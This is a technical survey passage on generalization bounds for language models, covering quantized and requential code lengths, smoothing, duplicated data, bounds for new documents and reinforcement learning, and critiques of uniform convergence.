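| Bits per parameter | C log V | Smoothing cost | Predicted quantization gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 1.59 | 2.59 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 1.64 |
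| 4 | 1.50 | 0.42 | 0.035 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 0.49 | 0.010 | 2.38 |

With 3 bits, the limit is 0.3 nats tighter than with the 4 bits used in the experiments, a difference about three times the contribution of the whole loss-variation term. If the formula still holds at 690 billion parameters, the gap at 3 bits grows to 0.68 nats and 4 bits becomes the better choice. The best number of bits would then rise with scale, whereas the curvature argument implies that it should fall.

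Extra bits are cheap for models trained far past the compute-optimal point. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 1,900 tokens for each, the formula predicts a quantization gap of 0.40 nats at 4 bits, four times everything else in the limit. At 7 bits the gap falls to 0.02, while the rest of the limit rises only from 0.10 to 0.13. (This stretches the formula to about 70 times more tokens than the Pythia checkpoints had seen.)

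Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both of the 2024 scaling laws attribute to the data an effect of the learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and developers usually lower it toward the end of a run. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the quantization error stayed nearly flat for some ten trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. They also trained a model with 160 million parameters for various lengths between about 10 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end each time, and the quantization errors were about equal. On this account, the gap need not grow with the amount of training text, although their experiments do not show it shrinking either.

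Their result supports the suspicion of Finzi and colleagues that the drop in the learning rate caused the 12-billion-parameter model to fail. It was the only model whose checkpoint came from the end of training. Size alone is an unlikely cause, because the Pythia formula predicts a gap of only 0.04 nats for a model of that size. The Pile, with about 206 billion tokens, is also too small to supply 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 240 billion. Repeated text does not add data points, so the model's C would be 0.16 and C log V would be 1.75 nats.

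If the learning rate is the cause, the smaller models had an advantage too. Their compute-optimal checkpoints come from the middle of runs that went on to 300 billion tokens, before the learning rate had finished falling. A developer who planned a run of 20 tokens per parameter would lower the learning rate before stopping and get a better model that is harder to round. The empirical risk in the bound would be lower and the quantization gap higher than in the Pythia measurements. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints, which Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found to reduce the quantization error, might offset some of the increase in the gap.

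## Shorter descriptions of the network

For a compute-optimal model, nearly all of the Freedman-type bound on the generalization gap depends only on the complexity C, so the main way left to tighten the bound is to shorten the description of the network.

Multiplying the number of parameters by the bits per parameter gives a crude measure of a network's description length. The result is the same for an untrained network, a network trained on one page and a network trained on a trillion tokens. But anyone can rebuild the untrained network from its architecture and random seed, which fit in a few lines of code. Rebuilding the network trained on one page takes only those lines and the page.

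### Describing a network by its training text

Prequential coding describes a network through the data that trained it. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of the starting network h₀ and the training program. The sender encodes the first token using the probabilities from h₀, which takes as many nats as the loss of h₀ on that token. The receiver decodes the token, and both sides train on it and get the same h₁. They repeat this to the end of the text. The length of the message is the sum of the losses recorded during training, or the area under the loss curve. The receiver ends up with the text and the trained network without being sent any weights.

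*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) measured the lengths of such messages for image classifiers. Without a network, the labels of the 50,000 training images in the CIFAR-10 dataset take 166 kilobits. The weights of a good classifier take more than 428 megabits at 32 bits each. The prequential code takes 45 kilobits, and the network it produces classifies 93.3 percent of test images correctly.

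Text is much less predictable than image labels. With an average loss of 2 nats per token and 20 tokens per parameter, the prequential code of a language model takes 40 nats, or 58 bits, per parameter, which is more than storing the weights at full 32-bit precision. Most of the code records the writers' particular word choices, and it keeps growing as more text is encoded, even after the network has stopped improving.

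### Subtracting the final loss

Finzi and colleagues try to remove the part of the message that describes only the text. The shortest program that produces both the text and the network is about as long as two programs together: the shortest one for the network, and the shortest one that produces the text given the network. The length for the network alone is therefore a difference. They estimate the first quantity from the recorded losses and the second from the final network's losses on the same text:

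information in the network ≈ sum of recorded losses − sum of the final network's losses.

This is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

The Chinchilla scaling law predicts how the estimate grows. The average of B/kʷ over a run of D tokens is about 1/(1 − w) times its final value, so the subtraction leaves

w/(1 − w) × B/Dʷ

nats per token. For w = 0.37, this is 0.59 times the part of the loss that more data could still remove. The total grows like D^0.63, so C falls as the training text gets longer, even if the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed.

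For the Pythia models, the estimate from the actual loss curves is about 6 × 10⁵ × N^0.5 bits, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. This is 19 bits per parameter for a model with a billion parameters and 7 bits for one with 6.9 billion, so the resulting bounds are worse than those from 4-bit quantization. The fitted curve crosses 4 bits per parameter at about 22 billion parameters, while the paper's text puts the crossover at about 20 billion and a figure caption puts it at about 30 billion. The fit is too uncertain to show which is right, because varying the exponent from 0.4 to 0.6, with the estimate at a billion parameters held fixed, moves the crossover from 13 billion to 49 billion.

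A more serious problem is that the subtraction does not give a valid code length. *Requential Coding* (Shikai Qiu and colleagues, July 2026) calls it a heuristic, because no receiver could rebuild the network from a message of that length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that both sums are upper limits on the lengths of the shortest programs, and subtracting one that is too high gives a result that is too low.

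An artificial example shows that this can produce a false guarantee. The text is a long series of fair coin flips, and the learner gives each face a probability of one half until its last update, when it switches to a network that has memorized the series imperfectly. At about 73 percent of positions, this network gives a probability of 0.9 to the face that occurred, and at the others it gives 0.9 to the wrong face. Its average training loss is 0.69 nats, the same as the recorded average, so the subtraction gives a code length of zero. But its expected loss on redrawn flips is 1.20 nats. The true gap is therefore 0.51 nats, while the bound would allow almost none. No ordinary training procedure behaves like this, but a proof has to rule it out.

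Yang and colleagues identify a condition under which the subtraction does limit a description length, at least on average. The final network must give the training labels a probability at least as high as their probability given the trained weights. The latter probability accounts for all the label sequences that could have led to the same weights. The coin-flip learner violates this condition. Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold for classifiers that fit their training labels almost perfectly, and to fail for networks that underfit or memorize heavily. They leave large-scale language pretraining, where the loss stays far from zero, to future work.

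In their experiments, the subtraction had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap in loss across 540 CIFAR-10 classifiers. On CIFAR-100, it was negative for three of 99 networks, all badly underfitted. The guarantee they derive is much weaker than the correlation suggests, because it multiplies the expected subtraction by 2/δ, which is 40 when δ = 0.05. If we use Blier and Ollivier's 0.9 bits per CIFAR-10 image as a rough value for the subtraction, the bound is vacuous.

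### Recording a choice instead of a text

Qiu and colleagues shorten the message by changing the training data. If a network has learned from a large random sample of text, another sample from the same source would have worked about as well, so the message doesn't need to reproduce a particular text. In their method, requential coding, a student network trains on text it generates, and a teacher network, which learns from real data, selects which samples to use.

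Sender and receiver first agree on the student's starting weights, its training program and a random seed. Each step then has four parts:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text. Since both sides use the same seed, they get the same list.
2. The sender compares the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each candidate and accepts one, by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random sample from the teacher.
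3. The sender records the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The receiver regenerates that candidate, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

The recorded numbers, the seed and the training program together are a complete description of the final student, so the receiver never needs the teacher or the real data.

In the earlier example with "rain" and "snow", suppose that after "heavy" the student gives "rain" a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.9. The simplest acceptance rule is rejection sampling, in which the sender accepts every "rain" and four ninths of the "snow" candidates. A candidate is an accepted "rain" with probability 0.8 and an accepted "snow" with probability 0.2 × 4/9 = 0.089, so the sender accepts the first candidate 89 percent of the time. "Rain" makes up 90 percent of the accepted words, which matches the teacher's probability.

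The theoretical cost of this choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the teacher from the student,

KL(teacher‖student) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) = 0.037 nats,

or 0.053 bits. Encoding the word itself with the student's probabilities takes 0.52 bits on average, ten times as much. If the teacher and the student agreed exactly, the sender would always accept the first candidate, however unpredictable the text.

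A message can't be shorter than one bit, so the saving appears only if one number selects many words at once. Qiu and colleagues prove that a message takes at most KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits on average, where KL is the divergence in bits for the whole batch. The table shows this bound for batches of independent words from the example.

| Words per message | KL (bits) | Limit on average message length (bits) | Encoding the words with the student's probabilities (bits) |
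|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 70 | 522 |
| 100,000 | 5,293 | 5,323 | 52,193 |

Rejection sampling does not reach this limit because the length of its index depends on the largest possible ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. For 1,000 words, that ratio is 1.125 to the power of 1,000, so the index would take about 170 bits. A better acceptance rule reaches the limit by giving the candidates increasing random arrival times, multiplying each candidate's time by the student's probability divided by the teacher's, and accepting the candidate with the smallest product.

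Information theorists call the general problem relative entropy coding. *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding* (Hill, Alajaji and colleagues, 2026) explains that a logarithmic overhead of this kind is unavoidable in general. It also shows that plain rejection sampling comes within 1.44 bits of the optimum if the index is given a better code. But that code requires the receiver to know in advance how likely each of the sender's possible distributions is, so a receiver who knows nothing about the teacher can't use it.

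### Choosing a teacher

The total code length is close to the sum of the divergences over all training steps. On a plot, this is roughly the area between the student's and teacher's loss curves, which is much smaller than the area above the final loss.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* relates the two areas by showing that subtracting the final loss approximates requential coding with a fixed teacher that already matches the data. This teacher is far ahead of the student for most of the run, so every early step adds a lot to the code length. For small differences, the divergence grows with the square of the distance between teacher and student, so a teacher half as far ahead adds only about a quarter as much per token. In the paper's experiments, the subtraction was typically several times larger than the requential code, but the coin-flip example shows that this is not guaranteed.

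Qiu and colleagues start the teacher from the same weights as the student and train it on real data, so the two networks learn in similar ways. They also average the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes random movements that the student would otherwise have to follow. Occasionally they pause the student, reset the teacher to a copy of it, and train the teacher until it regains its previous loss. This adds nothing to the code but uses extra real data, so when they compute C, they divide by the number of real tokens the teacher has processed.

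### The certified network and its code

Requential coding gives a short description of the student, so the resulting guarantee covers the student with smoothed predictions, not the teacher. To apply the method to an existing model such as LLaMA2, a developer would have to train a student to imitate that model, and the guarantee would cover only the student. By contrast, anyone can compute the length of a quantized description from the finished weights alone.

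A union bound requires only that the code exists, so nobody has to send the messages to obtain the guarantee. Sending them would be impractical, since finding a suitable candidate takes about 2^KL attempts, or nine quadrillion for the 1,000-word batch above. Qiu and colleagues therefore sample each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same distribution of training runs as sending the messages would, and add up the divergences. Their procedure takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

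The sum limits the mean length of each message given everything before it, but the bound requires the messages' actual lengths. The difference between a message's length and its conditional mean is a martingale difference. Qiu and colleagues limit its conditional variance, add up the variances and apply Chebyshev's inequality to show that the total length exceeds its limit by ten standard deviations or more with probability at most 1 percent. For a FineWeb model with 100 million parameters, ten standard deviations are less than 1 percent of the code length.

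Freedman's inequality would need only about three standard deviations and a range term, but it requires a bounded range, and the length of a message has no maximum. Chebyshev's inequality is good enough here because the excess is so small, though it adds 1 percentage point to the probability that the final guarantee fails.

### Bounds from the shorter code

Qiu and colleagues use this code length in the 2025 Freedman-type bound with the same δ = 0.01 and 1,000 values of θ. For compute-optimal language models, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter. The table compares the descriptions for a model with a billion parameters, 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. The subtraction uses the Pythia fit, and the full prequential code assumes an average recorded loss of 2 nats.

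| Description | Bits per parameter | C | C log V (nats) | Valid code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prequential code | 58 | 2.0 | 21.6 | yes |
| Weights at 32 bits | 32 | 1.1 | 12.0 | yes |
| Prequential code minus final losses | 19 | 0.66 | 7.1 | no |
| Weights at 4 bits | 4 | 0.139 | 1.5 | yes |
| Requential code | about 1 | 0.035 | 0.4 | yes |

With the smoothing penalty and loss variation from the previous section, the bound on the generalization gap is about 0.63 nats at 1 bit per parameter, compared with 2.04 at 4 bits.

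The FineWeb experiments use models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the requential bound is lower than the bound for 4-bit weights, even though Qiu and colleagues assume that the 4-bit weights have no quantization error. The requential bound also improves with scale. Across the five largest models, bits per parameter fall as a power of model size. If that trend continues, C goes to zero and so does the certified gap. Finzi and colleagues made the same extrapolation in 2025 from the subtraction, while the new version uses a valid code. Both extend a fitted line beyond the models tested.

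The trend also holds with a fixed amount of data. With 2 billion training tokens from OpenWebText, the bound on the loss falls from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as models grow from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. A 4-bit code for the largest model would have a C of 0.34, because there are only eight training tokens per parameter.

These figures are not comparable with the token-level bounds for GPT-2. Each token here is one of 96 characters, so uniform guessing has a loss of only 4.6 nats, and C log V is less than half as large as it is for GPT-2 at the same C.

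At the compute-optimal budget of about 5 billion characters, the certified gap for the 247-million-parameter student is 0.26 nats. By the formula for the bound, C is therefore at most 0.017, or half a bit per parameter. The rounded smoothing term √(2C) probably accounts for more than half of the gap. Replacing it with the unrounded expression would tighten the bound by roughly another 0.09 nats.

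More parameters do not necessarily mean a longer code. Larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss on all three datasets, the third of which consists of images. Qiu and colleagues also trained ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, on a single stream of accepted samples. The code needed to reach a given loss shrank as they added networks, up to eight of 77 million parameters each. Some of this gain comes from extra computation, because a larger student also makes a better decoder.

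### Repeated data

A quantized description has the same length after one pass through the data as after ten, so a bound based on it keeps improving as long as the training loss keeps falling, even if the network has begun to memorize the data.

The requential code grows with every step, but repeating the training data adds no data points. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over 100 million tokens. The bound was tightest after about one pass. The training loss kept falling after that, but the terms that depend on C rose faster, so the bound got worse.

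Qiu and colleagues interpret this as predicting gradual overfitting. The rising bound is limited evidence for that, because an upper limit can rise while the true gap stays small. The code also never gets shorter, even when later training overwrites what the student learned earlier. Once the training loss levels off, the bound must therefore get worse whether or not the network is memorizing. A code that could drop forgotten information would distinguish the two cases, but Qiu and colleagues leave open how to build one.

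## Assumptions that strain for large networks

A shorter code tightens the guarantee without changing what it covers. The Freedman-type bound for language models still concerns a smoothed, quantized network, evaluated on redrawn tokens of its training text, under a code fixed before that text is seen. Some of these conditions can be repaired with a penalty of half a nat, but others determine whether the guarantee applies to the way people use the network.

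### A loss with a maximum

The bound requires a limit on how far a loss can exceed its centre. Prediction smoothing provides one, and for a compute-optimal network with 4-bit weights the best mixing weight is α = 0.12. Smoothing adds at most 0.13 nats to any loss, so the smoothed network predicts almost as well as the original. However, it is useless for generating text, because about one token in eight would be drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and only 7 percent of 20-token sentences would contain no random token.

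A smaller α mostly fixes this problem. With α = 0.001, the guarantee covers a network that inserts one random token in a thousand. The range grows from 12.9 to 17.7 nats, and the range and smoothing terms together rise from 1.9 to 2.5 nats.

Another way to cap the loss is to limit the scores the network computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) assumes that every score lies between −B and B, which keeps the loss below 2B + log V. With B = 10 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum loss is 30.8 nats, and the term ΔC is 4.3 nats, compared with 1.8 with smoothing.

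Bounds that assume only a finite variance, such as Haddouche and Guedj's, do not require a maximum loss but need a value for the variance. For an unsmoothed language model, that means knowing how often the source produces tokens to which the network assigns almost no probability.

Bounds on error rates need no smoothing, because each error is either 0 or 1 and mixing in the uniform distribution does not change which token has the highest probability. The 47.5 percent upper bound on the top-1 error of LLaMA2-7B therefore holds for the quantized network without smoothing.

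### Copies in the training text

The martingale proof does not assume that documents are independent. Finzi and colleagues join all documents into one stream and take the conditional mean of each loss given everything earlier in the stream, while the network sees only its context window. If the documents are independent, the redrawn token has the same distribution as it would given only the earlier tokens in its own document. If they are dependent, the theorem still holds, but the tokenwise risk is then measured on tokens redrawn given the earlier documents as well.

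In the two-token example, suppose a weather site publishes "light", followed by "rain" or "snow" with equal probability, and 9,999 other sites copy the text. The crude network, fixed in advance, has a loss of 0.22 nats on "rain" and 1.61 on "snow", so its expected loss after "light" is 0.92. If the original text is "light rain", which happens with probability one half, the loss is 0.22 on all 10,000 copies, 0.69 nats below the expected value. If the copies were counted as independent data points, Azuma's inequality would allow a shortfall of only 0.017 nats at δ = 0.05, so the resulting bound would fail half the time.

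The result changes if we condition on the whole stream so far. The original has a conditional mean loss of 0.92 nats, but each copy has a conditional mean of 0.22, because the earlier part of the stream already contains the text being copied. The martingale differences are therefore zero from the second text onward, and the average over all 10,000 is 0.00007. The inequality holds, but it now bounds an average conditional mean of about 0.22 nats, while the network's expected loss on a newly written weather report is 0.92.

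The same thing happens when a trained network has memorized a document that appears many times. Only the first appearance reveals the memorization, because a redrawn token there would often differ from the memorized one.

Suppose that 30 percent of the tokens in a corpus belong to exact copies of earlier documents. Almost all of the gap must then come from the other 70 percent, so the copied tokens effectively do not count as data points, and the limit for the remaining tokens is the overall limit divided by 0.7. For the compute-optimal model, whose overall limit is 2.04 nats, that gives about 2.9 nats.

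Removing exact copies before training and counting only the remaining tokens solves this part of the problem. Paraphrases, quotations and standard legal text are harder to handle because each token in them carries some new information, and measuring how much would require knowing the true probabilities of the source.

### New documents

Even if the corpus contains no duplicated text, the tokenwise risk is evaluated on the contexts of the training text. For example, a source might flip a coin once to decide whether the entire corpus will be in English or French. If the corpus is in English, a network that cannot predict French text can have a very low tokenwise risk. The corpus has only one observation of the choice of language, though it has nine billion observations of next tokens.

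In real text, writers make such choices once per document, when they settle on a topic, a format and a style. A guarantee for new documents must therefore treat each document as one sample. At OpenWebText's 1,130 tokens per document, a compute-optimal network with 4-bit weights has a complexity of about 157 nats per document, so any bound like those in the earlier sections is vacuous. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they bound only the tokenwise gap. They find it intuitive that good predictions on the training contexts should carry over to whole sequences, but say that this step is not yet fully understood.

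Several recent papers do bound the loss on new sequences, by assuming more about the source or by measuring the whole class of networks. Kavian and colleagues assume that the training data consist of independent sequences and that each token depends only on the k tokens before it. They also need the source to forget its past. Their mixing time is the number of steps after which two different starting points lead to nearly the same distribution of later tokens. With M tokens in total, they prove

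expected gap ≤ (2B(1 + 2k) + log V) √(τI/(2M)).

Here I is the mutual information between the training data and the trained weights, which measures how much the weights reveal about the data. The factor τ is computed from the mixing time. The bound limits the average gap over possible training sets, not the gap for a particular training run.

The formula shows which quantities matter, but it gives very large numbers for language models. The factor τ is at least 4, even if the tokens are independent. The mutual information cannot exceed the code length, so I/M is at most 0.139 for a compute-optimal model with 4-bit weights. With that value, B = 10 and a context of 1,024 tokens, the limit is more than 20,000 nats.

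Kavian and colleagues also prove a version without the factor 1 + 2k, in which τ describes how quickly the whole context window's dependence on its past fades. Overlapping windows share tokens, so this τ must be at least 4k. The limit is then at least 520 nats for the same I/M, and the mutual information would have to be more than 2,000 times smaller to bring the limit below 10.8 nats, the loss from uniform guessing.

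The mixing assumption may fail for text. A source that writes either 010101… or 101010… has an infinite mixing time because its first token determines all the others, and a document's subject usually affects its text throughout. In experiments on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, a longer context lowered both training and test loss, but it lowered training loss more, so the gap between them widened. This suggests a drawback of longer contexts that tokenwise bounds do not capture, since context length does not appear in the tokenwise theorem.

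Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, assume that the probability of the next token depends on two functions. One describes short-range grammar and is common to all documents, so a network can learn it from the entire corpus. The other represents a document's subject and is drawn anew for each document, so the network has to infer it from the document itself.

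Without some such structure, the network would have to learn each document's patterns by counting, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion two-token contexts. Their guarantee covers new documents, but only for predicting the last token. They say the model is not meant for generating text. In particular, its functions are bounded, so it cannot give most tokens probabilities near zero, although most tokens are nearly impossible at any given point in real text.

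*On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels. Its bound allows for dependence between tokens and involves the number of sequences, the maximum sequence length and the number of parameters. Because the bound covers the whole class of networks, it doesn't get tighter when the trained network is unusually easy to compress.

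A guarantee for new documents would still only weakly constrain the text that a network generates. If the network's expected loss on new text exceeds a perfect predictor's by ε nats per token, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of real and generated text over n tokens is nε. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that a text has any particular property, such as containing a false statement, then differs between real and generated text by at most √(nε/2). This bound reaches 1, and so becomes vacuous, after 20 tokens if ε = 0.1 and after a single token if ε = 2. Small errors can push the network into contexts that no human writer would have produced, where the training text gives no evidence about the network's behaviour.

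### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model to follow instructions before people use it, and the pretraining guarantee does not cover the fine-tuned network. Extending the guarantee takes few extra bits, because the new network can be described as the old one plus the change. But the extended guarantee would still bound the loss on redrawn tokens of web pages, whereas users of a chat assistant care about its answers.

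Bounds for reinforcement learning concern the answers directly. Zhu and colleagues study training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on generated code. They treat the prompts as independent draws from one source and the score as bounded, so they can use Hoeffding's inequality without martingales or smoothing.

A language model picks each token at random, so its expected score on a prompt is an average over a huge number of possible answers. Zhu and colleagues handle this randomness with the Gumbel-max trick. They divide the network's score for each token by the sampling temperature, add an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution, and pick the token with the highest total. This reproduces the network's own probabilities exactly. It also makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt, the network and the noise, and the distribution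 of the noise does not depend on the network.

The base model, Qwen3.5-4B, has about four billion parameters, which stay frozen. The certified student adds a change described by 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a blog post on the work by the same three researchers, explains why the change has to be so small. With 500,000 prompts and a target penalty of 0.1, the description of the change must fit in a few kilobytes, more than 500 times smaller than the smallest standard LoRA update.

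The table lists the paper's description lengths and the penalties its formula gives at δ = 0.05. A penalty is the maximum amount by which the student's accuracy on new prompts can fall below its measured accuracy.

| Task | Training prompts | Description of the change (bits) | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
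| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The certified accuracies are 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracies. The students retain 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy. The teachers add a much larger trained change to the same base model, and the guarantee does not cover them.

Both parts of the penalty could be reduced. Zhu and colleagues correct for the choice of network twice, once for the randomness of the prompts and once for the randomness of the answers. The second correction is unnecessary because they generate the evaluation answers after training, with fresh noise. Dropping it would reduce the penalty by about one percentage point in mathematics.

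A variance-based inequality would tighten the bound more. The bound depends on the student's success rate on each prompt, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If these rates were spread evenly, their variance would be 1/12 instead of the 1/4 that Hoeffding's inequality allows for, and Bernstein's inequality would reduce the main term for mathematics from 7.7 to about 5.2 points.

The guarantee covers prompts from the same source as the training prompts. Independence also matters more here than in the token-level bounds. If a dataset contains many rewordings of one problem, the proof cannot discount them, because it does not take earlier prompts into account. Zhu and colleagues also tested each student on the other three tasks, using labelled examples from those tasks. Nine of the twelve resulting guarantees were above the base model's accuracy, but they are ordinary test-set bounds with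 no code-length term.

When no program can check a language model's answers, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model learns from answers written by earlier versions of the language model, and reinforcement learning then moves the language model toward different answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the error that using a reward model adds. With scores between 0 and 1, the added error is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data, multiplied by a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the root-mean-square ratio of how often the new model produces each answer to how often that answer appears in the old data.

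Suppose the reward model is right about 99 percent of the answers in its training data and overrates the other 1 percent by a full point, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.1. If reinforcement learning shifts the new model toward the overrated kind of answer until it makes up half of the output, the coverage coefficient is 5.0 and the limit is 0.50. The actual error is also 0.50, so the limit is tight. Collecting more prompts would not reduce it.

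Tang and colleagues also need an upper bound on the penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. That penalty is the logarithm of a probability ratio, which is unbounded, so they clip it, as developers often do for stability. Like smoothing, clipping narrows the range but changes the objective, and the resulting mismatch does not shrink as the data grow.

### Choices that depend on the data

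Because the union bound covers every network in the code, a researcher can compare checkpoints or learning rates on the training data and keep the network with the lowest bound, without adding a further penalty for the selection.

Changing the code after seeing the data breaks the proof. In the extreme case, someone could train a network, assign it the one-bit codeword 0, and report a complexity of almost zero. More ordinary choices can also break the proof, but a few extra bits are enough to repair it. Zhu and colleagues tried ten numbers of quantization levels and added 4 bits to the description to say which one they used. They also included the values of the five levels, at 16 bits each, because training determined them.

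Wilson's general rule is that the prior can include the architecture and every constant that the data did not determine. Developers do use data to pick architectures, but naming one out of a thousand takes only 10 bits. A tokenizer fitted to the training text also belongs in the description. At 100 bits per entry, a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 5 million bits, which adds 0.0004 nats per token on a corpus of nine billion tokens.

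A more serious problem arises when the decoder contains the data. In the reinforcement-learning bounds, the decoder includes the frozen weights of Qwen3.5-4B, so the proof requires these weights to be independent of the prompts. But the general-knowledge prompts include public question sets such as ARC and MMLU, which were on the web for years before this model was trained. If the base model had memorized the answers to a tenth of the prompts, it could score up to ten points higher on them than on new ones, about as much as the largest penalty in the table. Including the base model's weights in the description would make the bound vacuous. Using prompts written after the base model's training data ended would avoid the problem.

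The LLaMA2 bounds do not have this problem, because there the code length covers all the weights.

### Whether the bounds explain anything

A valid, non-vacuous bound may still fail to explain why networks generalize. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, make this criticism of uniform convergence, the method of proving that the empirical and population risks are close for all candidate networks at once. The union bound over codes uses this method.

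In one experiment, five-layer networks were trained on images of handwritten digits until they classified 99 percent of the examples correctly by a wide margin. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights rose by a factor of nearly 5. Larger training batches reduced the problem. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers whether such bounds fail because margins are wide only around the training points, and finds no strong evidence for this. Code-length bounds behave better as data grows, because the complexity of a network with a fixed number of bits per parameter falls in proportion to 1/m.

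Nagarajan and Kolter's theoretical argument also applies to code lengths. Their example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few signal coordinates, which determine the label, and D noise coordinates, where D is much larger than the number of examples m. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step for each example. With their choice of scales, the signal coordinates contribute 4 to the score of the correct label on any input. The noise coordinates contribute almost nothing on a new input, but they contribute another 32 on a training input because the weights contain that input's own noise. The classifier therefore correctly labels the training data and nearly all new data.

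Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input changes the score of the correct label to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier is wrong on every example. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is as probable as the original. A uniform bound may fail on a fraction δ of all possible datasets, but avoiding these errors would require excluding one dataset from nearly every such pair, or about half of all datasets. Any uniform bound on the difference between the two risks is therefore close to 1, even if it covers only the classifiers that training can produce.

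On the reversed dataset, a classifier with low test error has high empirical error, whereas a generalization bound is meant to rule out classifiers with low empirical error and high test error. Nagarajan and Kolter note that a purely one-sided argument could avoid their result, but they know of no easy way to construct one. A short calculation shows that the union bound over codes does not avoid it.

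Suppose every classifier that training produces has a population error of at most ε. A fixed classifier with error at most ε errs on all m examples of a random dataset with probability at most εᵐ. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, no such classifier with a code length below m log(1/ε) − log(1/δ) errs on all m examples. The reversed dataset is also a random dataset, and the trained classifier errs on all of it, so the trained classifier, rounded finely enough to have a code, must nearly always have a code at least that long.

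For ε = 0.01, the complexity is at least about 4.6 nats per example. For a classifier with no training errors, the binary KL bound then guarantees only that the error is at most 99 percent, even though this bound already accounts for the variance of right-or-wrong losses. Measuring the variance cannot help, because the weights store a great deal of information about the noise.

Setting the noise weights to zero gives a simple classifier with a short code, a small error and a good guarantee. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this guarantee does not explain why the original classifier generalizes. They conjecture that deep networks also have a simple overall decision boundary with many small irregularities near the training points, and that compression and added noise yield good bounds partly by removing these irregularities. They also trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish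 points on two spheres. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, even though its test error kept falling as the training set grew.

Wilson defends code-length bounds against the broader claim that deep learning requires a new theory of generalization. In 2021 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed that any good measure of generalization must distinguish a network trained on real labels from one trained on random labels. Rademacher complexity fails this test for large networks because it depends only on what the class of networks could fit. Code-length and PAC-Bayes bounds pass it, since Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for real digits and vacuous ones for randomized data.

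Wilson also argues that neural networks are not special. A polynomial of degree 150, with a stronger penalty on its higher-order terms, can fit pure noise perfectly and still fit simple data with a simple curve. These points address the charge that large networks are too flexible for existing theory, but not the objection that the guarantee covers a different network from the original.

Nagarajan and Kolter's objection applies less to language models trained for one pass over their data. Their classifier has far more noise coordinates than examples, while a compute-optimal language model has 20 training tokens per parameter. Storing its parameters at 4 bits each therefore takes 0.139 nats per token, not 4.6. Rounding the parameters also changes little, since it raised Qwen3-32B's loss on web text by only 0.019 nats. The opposing camps also overlap, since Kolter and Wilson both helped write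 the 2025 paper on the Freedman-type bound.

Even if the certified and original networks behave identically, the bound takes a short description as its input and does not explain why training produces a network that has one. Finzi and colleagues concede that this leaves the complexity of language models unexplained, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks compress better.

According to Wilson, as networks grow, the region of weights where the loss is low and flat takes up a larger share of the weights that fit the data, and weights in flat regions need less precision. In experiments that Wilson cites, networks whose weights were drawn at random until they fitted the training data generalized about as well as trained ones. This suggests that simple solutions are common among those that fit, and that gradient descent need not be biased toward them.

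Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, try to build an explanation into the bound. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their complexity term counts the around 10,000 features the model uses over a whole dataset, instead of its billions of parameters. But they freeze both networks and compute the bound on held-out text. They concede that a plain Hoeffding bound would be tighter, but object that it "provides no structural insight".

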